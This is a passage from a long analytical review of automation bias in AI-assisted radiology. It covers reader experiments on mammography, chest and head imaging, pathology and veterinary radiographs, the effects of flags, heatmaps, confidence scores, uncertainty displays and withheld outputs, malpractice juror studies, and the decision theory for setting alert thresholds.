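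These differences are small, but large next to an average gain of half a point. The calibration result is plausible, since radiologists who can tell when their own judgement is shaky know when to let the software change their mind. But it narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.054) when Martin gave each radiologist equal weight, and it was not significant with two other measures of calibration. Neither association was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that may be the group Yu and colleagues studied. A department could reasonably test its radiologists' calibration out of interest, but the evidence doesn't yet justify using the scores to decide who works with AI.

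Differences between radiologists also appear outside experiments. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Radiologists could have learned that the flags were good or just got used to agreeing, but we can't tell which from agreement rates because they don't show who was right.

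### Twelve wrong suggestions on mammograms

Agarwal's radiologists gave AI too little weight, but those in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, seemed to give it far too much. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves so that they could control which were wrong. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

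RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes below and reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
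| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far the ratings followed the suggested category when it was too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The size of the very experienced readers' advantage is uncertain because there were only five of them.

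The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between readings with correct AI suggestions and readings with wrong ones. Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have done alone or what share of correct readings the AI spoiled. If inexperienced readers would have rated 55% correctly without help, correct suggestions added about 25 points and wrong ones took away about 35. The comparison also depends on the two groups of mammograms being about equally hard, although it would be difficult to explain so wide a gap by harder images alone. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to much the same care.

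The simulated system was wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms (30%), which gave each radiologist far more chances to follow bad advice than a short session with good software would. The experiment can therefore show that a suggestion strongly influences readers at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic, which depends on how often the real software is wrong and on which images. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of image, some of which are also hard for people, whereas researchers can put a simulated error on any image.

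The readers also had reason to trust the system. After seeing ten correct suggestions out of ten, they could fairly expect about nine in ten of the next ones to be correct, but only seven in ten were. Radiologists who used the system for months might learn its real error rate and adjust. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes simulated reading experiments as hypothesis-generating for reasons like these. That seems fair for the numbers but a little harsh on the basic finding.

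### How readers can underweight AI and still follow its mistakes

Dratsch's figures may help explain how the two results fit together. If the accuracy rates in the table apply to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced about 64% and the very experienced about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion without looking would have scored 70%. By this estimate, the two less experienced groups did worse than blind copying, even though they appeared to over-rely on the suggestions. They disagreed with about one in five of the correct suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones.

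The radiologists' main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones, and giving the AI more or less weight overall wouldn't have solved it. If they had given it less weight, they would have avoided some of its errors but also rejected more of its correct suggestions.

A flag can also change a doubtful reading when the radiologist gives it very little weight. In the head CT example, the radiologist acts when suspicion exceeds one in three. At a weight of 0.26, a flag from the Erlangen detector raises a suspicion of 25% to about 38%, which is enough to prompt action. If the flag is false, the radiologist has made a commission error despite giving the software about a quarter of its proper weight. The falsely flagged chest radiographs in Bernstein's experiment were similarly doubtful. A false flag on a plainly normal image would have much less effect at the same weight.

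Experiments on automation bias report results for wrong suggestions separately. Giving any weight to a wrong suggestion can only do harm, so readers will always look too trusting in those cases. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over right and wrong predictions, so their results also show the harm of trusting too little. The two findings address different questions, and a department has to consider both.

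The form of the advice may matter as well. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a finished answer on the scale they were using and could adopt it as it was, while those in Agarwal's study had to turn a list of probabilities into a judgement. This might explain why Dratsch's radiologists appear so much more suggestible, but it is only a guess, because no experiment covered here compares the two forms directly.

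### Time pressure

The FDA's guidance on decision support assumes that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight people who work with tissue samples, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and clearly wrong on many of the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

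AI reduced the typical error in the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. By that measure, a wrong prediction overturned a correct first estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct prediction led to a wrong estimate being corrected.

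| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates overturned by a wrong prediction | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI prediction, all assessments | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate, all assessments | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The countdown didn't make these reversals more common, but the errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for that is thin, because each average comes from 19 cases whose errors varied by around 20 points, so a difference of 8 points could easily be chance. The change in weights is better supported. A separate measure of how far experts moved towards the AI also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Hurried experts therefore relied on the software somewhat more,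 though few of them would have noticed the difference.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the prediction was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The rate at which experts who started out right accepted a wrong prediction must therefore be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of 25% even without AI. No expert assessed the images a second time without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 rescues.

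In this study, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a radiologist's confidence in an AI-assisted report may not mean that they have checked it.

A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy shift, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Clinical time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A radiologist with forty urgent scans can spend longer on one by making the others wait, and has to decide which one needs the extra time. Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results, with some finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others finding less.

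### Legal pressure

A flag can also change what a radiologist does without changing what they believe, by making it worse to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from their radiologists' recommendations that the median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss, which means acting when the probability of disease is above one in three. If a radiologist thinks that missing a flagged bleed would be three times as bad as missing an unflagged one, their threshold for flagged scans drops to one in seven, or about 14%. The underweighting radiologist from the start of this section, still only 17% sure of a bleed, would then act on the flag. A radiologist can therefore doubt a flag and still follow it up, as two of the nine readers in the aneurysm study said they would.

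Some evidence suggests that the fear is realistic. Bernstein, who led the experiment with false labels on chest radiographs, also ran a study with colleagues in which 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical lawsuit. *Nature Health* published the result in March 2026, and the preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain CT. The software correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. Doctors give a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

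All the jurors read about the same patient, scan and mistake. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result already visible. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without AI and then again with it. Among jurors told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002).

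AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see the double reading as deliberate professional judgement and the single reading as passive deference to the machine. The explanation for the single reading doesn't fit the story very well, because that radiologist had overruled the machine. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had tried harder, though more than half of them still blamed the one who did so.

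Jurors knew that the flag was right, which a radiologist never knows when reading the scan. Where most flags are false, most overrides are correct and never reach a court. The overrides that do reach court are mostly the incorrect ones, and in those cases the flag appears in the record as a warning that the radiologist ignored. A cautious radiologist may therefore follow up flags that they believe to be false. This can lead to unnecessary scans and treatment, but the patients who receive them are much less likely to sue than patients whose disease was missed.

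Telling jurors how often the software is wrong may reduce this pressure. An earlier experiment by the same group, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggested that jurors blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a health-care journal and news site, that other experiments by his group also found more sympathy among people who knew the error rate. For a case like the brain bleed, the relevant figure would be the share of that hospital's flags that are false.

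Dratsch proposes guarding against automation bias by making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. The jury experiment suggests that this could backfire. Being accountable for the quality of a reading gives radiologists a reason to look carefully, but they also have a reason to agree with the software if they expect to answer for disagreeing with it. In Bernstein's chest radiograph experiment, readers accepted slightly more false flags when they thought the AI result would stay on record, which fits this concern.

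The mock jurors read a short story and answered one question, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. According to AJMC's report on the study, the results can't predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the software fails to detect the abnormality. In that case the radiologist would have had no flag to overrule, and a jury might more easily forgive a miss that the software also made.

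## Which design choices change how a flag is used

A radiologist who reads a scan alone before seeing the AI result may fare better in court, but a department also needs to know whether that order produces better readings. Manufacturers and departments can choose when a flag appears and whether it comes with a mark, a score or an explanation. They can also choose what to tell radiologists about the software's errors, what the software shows when its result is uncertain, and what wording appears on a scan with no flag.

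### Before, during or after the first reading

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees the flag first starts from the software's answer and may not move far enough from it. Pesapane therefore advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI output.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read the same 40 radiographs of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI output with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. The software showed a confidence score for every finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. The rows on correct and incorrect AI output cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

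| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a recorded opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 s | 139 s |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

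Recording a first opinion reduced anchoring on the flag. The gap between 71% and 65% is weak evidence of this (p = 0.07, one-sided), but the scores allow a sharper test. Findings that score 59% and 61% are almost equally suspicious, yet only the second gets a triangle. At the threshold for a triangle, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among readers who saw the AI at once and by 11 points among those who recorded an opinion first (p < 0.01 for the difference). The second group had made nearly all its decisions before seeing any triangles, so most of its jump must have another cause. The 13-point difference is therefore a fairer estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24 points.

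The readers who gave their opinions before seeing the software's then anchored on them. They changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions, or 5% of those where they and the software disagreed. The software was 94% accurate and these readers 90%, which implies that the software was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. A majority vote of other radiologists set the reference answers, so "right" is partly a matter of opinion, but these readers still changed far too few decisions.

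Seeing the AI's result immediately raised readers' accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. By these figures, reading the scan first would give better overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings. But the figures are imprecise, and accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally. Even when the AI was right, readers who saw its result immediately missed slightly more of the findings that were present (11% versus 8%), though this could be chance.

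Readers reported flagged findings that need immediate care about as often whether they saw the AI's output at once (67%) or after recording their own opinion (65%). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Recording an opinion first may therefore have less effect on urgent findings such as brain bleeds than on minor ones, but the study can't settle this because it had only 19 readers, who looked at single images of dogs.

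Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result didn't measurably slow readers down, but reading times varied too much to rule out a real delay. It did make the software less popular. When asked whether the AI made them faster, readers who had recorded an opinion first gave it an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also seemed to engage with it less. When they reported a critical finding that the software had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for the other group.

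Another option is to show the AI result only when the radiologist asks for it. *Who Goes First?* cites experiments in which people had to request the AI's advice, or slow software made them wait for it while they worked on their own answer. People relied on the AI less and performed better, but took longer. This design can fail to catch an overlooked bleed, because a radiologist is most likely to ask for the result when in doubt, and the scan may have raised none.

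Screening programmes can have radiologists read each examination first without the software's marks and then with them. MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening, used this order, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The trial can't show how much the order helped, because the software also determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* provides more direct evidence from laboratory experiments, in which participants missed fewer cancers if they searched first.

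A triage flag has to appear before the reading, since its purpose is to get the scan read sooner. A department could move flagged scans up the queue without showing which ones had moved. This is untested, and radiologists might guess from a scan's position. Software that checks the signed report lets radiologists form their first opinion without seeing a flag, but it can create extra work. The amount depends on how many needless second looks it prompts for each additional bleed found, which differed more than tenfold between products in Stockholm.

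### Boxes, example images and heatmaps

A marked region is quicker to check than a flag that gives no location, but it can draw attention away from the rest of the scan. In Bernstein's experiment, readers detected cancers better when boxes marked the flagged regions, although practice may explain the improvement.

In a 2022 study of 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, researchers compared two ways of explaining AI advice. Each physician viewed eight chest radiographs and saw simulated advice after each one. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's image.

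When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. Agreeing quickly saves time when the software is right but results in a commission error when it is wrong. Among radiologists, boxes improved accuracy only when the stated confidence was low, while other physicians benefited only when it was high.

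The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether a box is better than a bare flag. It suggests that viewing the image first gives little protection against wrong advice. These physicians had all viewed the radiograph before the advice appeared, and when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong too. However, they had not committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and some would have been wrong without it.

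A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take radiographs). Each participant judged arm and hand radiographs from up to three patients. They judged each image first without AI, then after seeing its heatmap. They then saw the software's verdict on the whole examination, with its certainty as a percentage, and answered again. The software had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used in this study.

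| Accuracy | Without AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Everyone, abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Wrong output lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. All participants had answered before seeing any AI output, but recording a first opinion did not stop them from following the AI's mistakes.

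The 13.4-point gain probably overstates the effect of the verdict. The first answers were about single images, while the last was about the whole examination, after participants had seen all its views again. A fracture invisible from the front may be obvious from the side. The extra views should also have helped when the AI was wrong, so the harm from a wrong verdict may be larger than 4.8 points. The 4.8-point fall was not among the statistically significant results, and the published counts for students and radiographers don't quite add up to the totals. Many participants also used a phone rather than a diagnostic screen.

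The heatmap alone did not help when the software was right, and it significantly lowered accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality. A heatmap shows which areas led to the software's output but not what the output was, so participants had to guess whether a bright patch meant a fracture. If the brightest patch was not on the fracture, they may have given up a correct answer. Pesapane adds that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and recommends treating the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

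Explanations have had mixed results elsewhere. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, offers a likely reason. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the AI's answer and did harm when it didn't, for example when a correct answer came with an inaccurate explanation.

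When a flag is wrong, the mark that explains it should help the radiologist see the error. A mark on the falx, where product A put many of its false flags in Stockholm, does this, but a neat box around a harmless shadow does not. When manufacturers test marks, they should check how many false flags the marks help radiologists reject, as well as how many true ones they help them accept.

### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of disease

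Some software attaches a score to each flag, and a radiologist who sees 87 out of 100 may read it as an 87% chance of cancer. This is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 87% of the patients who score 87 have cancer. Software can rank patients very well without being calibrated. If a manufacturer halved every score, the ranking and the area under the ROC curve would stay the same, but a score of 87 would become 43.5.

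Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used a scale of this kind, stretching their model's scores so that 50 always divided negative from positive results. In the data they used to set this line, 31% of patients scored above it for pneumonia and 8% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A score of 50 did not mean a 50% chance of either disease.

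A score can also be calibrated in one place and wrong in another, because the chance of disease depends on prevalence. If the software's scores are otherwise distributed in the same way among diseased and healthy patients, the correction is:

$$\text{odds at this score, clinic} = \text{odds at this score, test set} \times \frac{\text{odds of disease, clinic}}{\text{odds of disease, test set}}$$

Suppose half the women in a test set have cancer, and 87% of those who score 87 have it. Their odds of cancer are 87 to 13, or about 6.7. If 6 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, the odds for a woman with the same score there are 6.7 × 6/994, or about 0.04, which is a chance of about 4%.

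High scores are also an unreliable guide to the software's certainty. Sarah Verboom, a doctoral researcher in mammography AI, told Healthcare in Europe that neural networks tend to be overconfident. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, the software missed an abnormality and displayed 99.3% confidence in that result.

A calibrated score tells readers more than a bare flag because it separates borderline results from strong ones, but they may not use it well. The veterinary radiologists could see the confidence score for every finding, and the red triangle at 60% still changed their decisions. Among the 220 physicians, the advice's stated confidence ranged from 65% to 94%, with no clear effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the advice. If a product shows both a score and a flag, the flag may influence readers more.

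### Telling radiologists how often the software is wrong

Radiologists tend to misjudge software because they go by the flags they happen to notice, and giving them general accuracy figures doesn't seem to be enough to correct this. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists saw such figures and fifty example patients before they began, and on average the AI still didn't make them more accurate. They all saw the figures, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without them.

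People quickly form their own impressions when they lack reliable figures. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 5. Over at most three examinations, the average fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they must have judged the software largely by whether they agreed with it. Some participants dropped out before the final rating, which may have affected the averages.

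The choice of figures could matter as much as the decision to disclose them. For the bleed detector in the teleradiology study, a department could give radiologists three accurate statements:

- About one flag in five is right.
- About one unflagged scan in 140 contains a bleed.
- The software misses about one bleed in four.

The last two describe the same missing flags, but the first may reassure a radiologist, while the second gives a reason to search. Showing both seems sensible, with figures from the hospital's own scans. None of the reading experiments described here compared radiologists who were given error rates with those who weren't, so the proposal is untested. It could also make radiologists quicker to dismiss true flags.

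### Displays that mark uncertain cases

Uncertainty displays try to show radiologists whether to trust the software on the scan they have open, which an overall error rate can't do. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one for mammography, presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026. The display places each case in one of three zones. In the first, radiologists can treat a positive AI result as reliable, and in the second, a negative one. In the third, the result is uncertain, and the display suggests that they rely on their own assessment.

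| Measure | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

It isn't clear whether the 95% sensitivity is that of the software alone or of radiologists using the display. Only the second would be evidence that the display changed how radiologists read scans, and it would be a large change. Hall compares "AI assessments" with unassisted reading, which suggests the figure is the software's. But the presentation's title refers to improved interpretation, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, calls for larger reader studies, which suggests that radiologists took part. The article doesn't give the number of readers or cases.

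The cases were very different from ordinary screening. A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that a third of the mammograms read as negative showed cancer, so roughly 40% to 55% of the women must have had cancer, assuming that specificity was above 50%. Specificity, precision and the area under the ROC curve showed no statistically significant differences. A rise in sensitivity from 62% to 95% at the same specificity would normally increase that area substantially, so the study may have been too small to measure these outcomes reliably. The results are too unclear to show that the three zones reduce automation bias, though the idea is reasonable.

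A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues applied uncertainty estimates to 41,469 past screening examinations to calculate what would happen if software alone decided the cases in which it was certain and radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that this would reduce radiologists' workload by 38%, with no change in recalls or cancers detected. This result reflects how well the software sorts cases. The radiologists had read those mammograms years earlier without knowing that software would be uncertain about some of them, so the calculation assumes that knowing this wouldn't change how they read.

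Verboom told AuntMinnie (*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*) that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI's output was uncertain. A display that prompts radiologists to rely on their own judgment in these cases therefore does so when they are more likely than usual to be wrong.

### What clinicians do when the software withholds its answer

Some designs go further and hide the AI output when it may do harm. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether people then behave as if there were no AI. Their participants were 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients, not radiologists. Most were physicians, and some were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

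Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using the history, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each contributing, and chose treatments. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score for every disease. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were mostly wrong, but still saw scores for the patient's other diseases.

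The table covers only diseases for which the researchers chose wrong or potentially harmful scores, so it compares performance where the AI was nearly always mistaken.

| Measure | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
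| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given but not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong scores restored clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI, but they now diagnosed fewer diseases that were absent and missed more that were present. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant, but the rise in untreated disease from 31% to 42% was. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

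Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message to mean the disease was absent. This would account for both the extra misses and the drop in false diagnoses. After the three cases without AI, every clinician in this group had to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so any misunderstanding persisted despite this check.

The scores still on the screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention. If a patient has a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily and seems to explain the breathlessness, so the clinician may stop looking for a second cause. Radiology software that reports several findings on one scan could have the same effect if it hides only some of its results.

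When scores were withheld, the share of disease left untreated was 2 points higher than without AI among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points higher among those who had not. Clinicians may learn from experience what a missing score means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

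Withholding scores was more likely to help in this experiment than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the correct diagnoses. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. Software in a hospital would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would still show the mistakes it was confident about. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the change. The result still undermines simulations that treat a withheld score as equivalent to having no AI.

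### The words on flagged and unflagged scans

"Suspected finding, review" describes a triage flag better than "abnormal" does, because it is a request to check the scan rather than a conclusion about it. Where only one flag in five is right, the word "abnormal" is wrong four times out of five, but it is still reasonable to request a review.

It is less certain whether a flag's wording changes how anyone reads the scan. The contrast between Bernstein's "Abnormal" label and Taib's scored prompts suggests that it might, but those studies also used different images, readers and tasks. Careful wording may not be enough, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment apparently treated a neutral phrase as a negative result. Changing "abnormal" to "suspected finding, review" would be very easy, but the experiments covered here did not test whether it helps.

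"Normal" is the worst label for an unflagged scan. A bleed detector can't establish that a head CT is normal, because it checks only for bleeding, and in the United States triage software may not report that a scan is normal. In Bernstein's study, radiologists missed cancers on images labeled "normal".

Showing nothing avoids a false statement, but radiologists can still take a missing prompt as reassurance, as Taib's readers apparently did. A missing prompt may also mean that the software found nothing, failed to process the scan or has not finished, and only the first is any evidence that the patient is healthy.

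A third option is to list what the software checked. An unflagged head CT might carry the note "Processed for bleeding; no flag. Not checked for tumour, fracture or blocked arteries. Misses about 1 bleed in 4." This would show that the analysis had finished and stop radiologists from assuming that the result covers other diseases. The proposal is untested, however, and could backfire. Radiologists who see the same note on hundreds of scans will probably stop reading it. Those who do read it may treat bleeding as ruled out, despite the stated miss rate, and concentrate on the diseases that the software didn't check.

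## Where to set the alert threshold, and whether unflagged scans can skip human reading

The software flags a scan when its score exceeds the alert threshold. If a manufacturer or hospital lowers the threshold, the software flags more scans. A few of these additional scans contain disease that the software would otherwise have missed, and the rest are false positives.

In mammography, each extra cancer flagged can come with a great many false flags. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a systematic review, pooled studies of a product called Transpara at several thresholds. At a threshold of 3, false positives came to 71.8% and false negatives to 0.02%, compared with 10.8% and 0.12% at a threshold of 9. The rise in false negatives is larger than it looks, because the review must be counting misses as a share of examinations, not of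 cancers. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the AI misses about one cancer in thirty at a threshold of 3 and about one in five at a threshold of 9.

Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a study by Milch and colleagues in which AI sorted mammograms by risk.

| What counts as a flag | Share of cancers flagged | Share of all women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| Elevated or intermediate risk | 94.0% | 41.8% |
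| Radiologists' own recalls, for comparison | 88.6% | 7.2% |

Among 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, also flagging the intermediate group would catch about 1.2 more cancers and add 278 flags, or roughly 235 flags for each extra cancer. The radiologists may already have been finding many of those cancers without the flags.

### The standard rule for when to act

Decision theory has a simple rule for this kind of choice. Let $M$ be the harm of missing disease, $F$ the harm of acting on a false alarm, and $p$ the probability of disease. Doing nothing has an expected harm of $pM$, and acting has an expected harm of $(1-p)F$. Acting is therefore better when

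$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{M}$$

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone whose threshold for treatment is a 5% risk considers untreated disease 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived separate thresholds for ordering a test and for treating without one.

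The alert threshold should depend on how much a flag changes what the radiologist does, because the radiologist decides whether to act on it. The radiologist can reject a false flag and avoid an unnecessary recall, or find a cancer that the software didn't flag. The rule of flagging a scan when the odds of disease exceed the ratio of the harm from a false flag to the harm from a missed case would be right if a flag led automatically to treatment or a recall.

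Suppose a flag raises the chance that the radiologist reports disease from $d_0$ to $d_1$ when disease is present, and from $f_0$ to $f_1$ when it is absent. Let $c$ be the harm of the time that a false flag takes up. The flag is then worth raising when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{(f_1 - f_0)\,F + c}{(d_1 - d_0)\,M}$$

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the standard rule puts the threshold at about 2%. If a flag raises detection from 60% to 90% and unnecessary recalls from 5% to 15%, the threshold falls to about 0.7%, ignoring the radiologist's time. With the same harms and recall rates, the threshold rises to about 9% if the radiologist would have found most of these cancers anyway, so that a flag raises detection only from 88% to 90%.

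The four chances also change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold usually makes a larger share of flags false, and radiologists who notice this may give each flag less attention. A lower threshold also makes disease rarer among unflagged scans, which gives radiologists more reason to hurry through them. The standard rule treats each scan separately, so it can't account for how false flags on some patients' scans affect the way a radiologist reads the next patient's.

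### The sensitivity of reader and software together

To choose a threshold, a department needs to know how many cancers the radiologist and the software find together. Out of 100 cancers, software with sensitivity $S$ flags $100S$ and leaves $100(1-S)$ unflagged. The radiologist finds some share of each group, so

$$\text{joint sensitivity} = S \times (\text{detection when flagged}) + (1 - S) \times (\text{detection when unflagged})$$

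Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for those cancers drops by 32 percentage points, as it did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Joint sensitivity then falls by 0.10 × 32, or 3.2 points. To break even, readers' detection rate for the other 90% has to be 3.2 / 0.9, or about 3.6 points, higher than it would be without AI. The table repeats the calculation for the two thresholds in Milch's study.

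| Software's sensitivity | Points lost overall through unflagged cancers | Gain needed on flagged cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 94.0% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90.0% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 74.4% | 8.2 | 11.0 |

The 32-point loss comes from an enriched test set, so these figures are only illustrations. A smaller loss would shrink them all in proportion. At 90% sensitivity, the gain on flagged cancers always has to be at least a ninth of the loss on unflagged ones to offset it.

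A strong reader who already finds 97% of the flagged cancers can add at most 3 points, which is not enough to prevent a net loss if the software misses 10% of cancers. Readers as a group can still gain overall. They gained 5.5 points in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, although that could have been chance. A large Swedish screening trial found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

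### False positives and reading time

The same approach works for healthy patients. If the software's specificity is $Sp$, then

$$\text{joint false-positive rate} = (1 - Sp) \times (\text{false reports when flagged}) + Sp \times (\text{false reports when unflagged})$$

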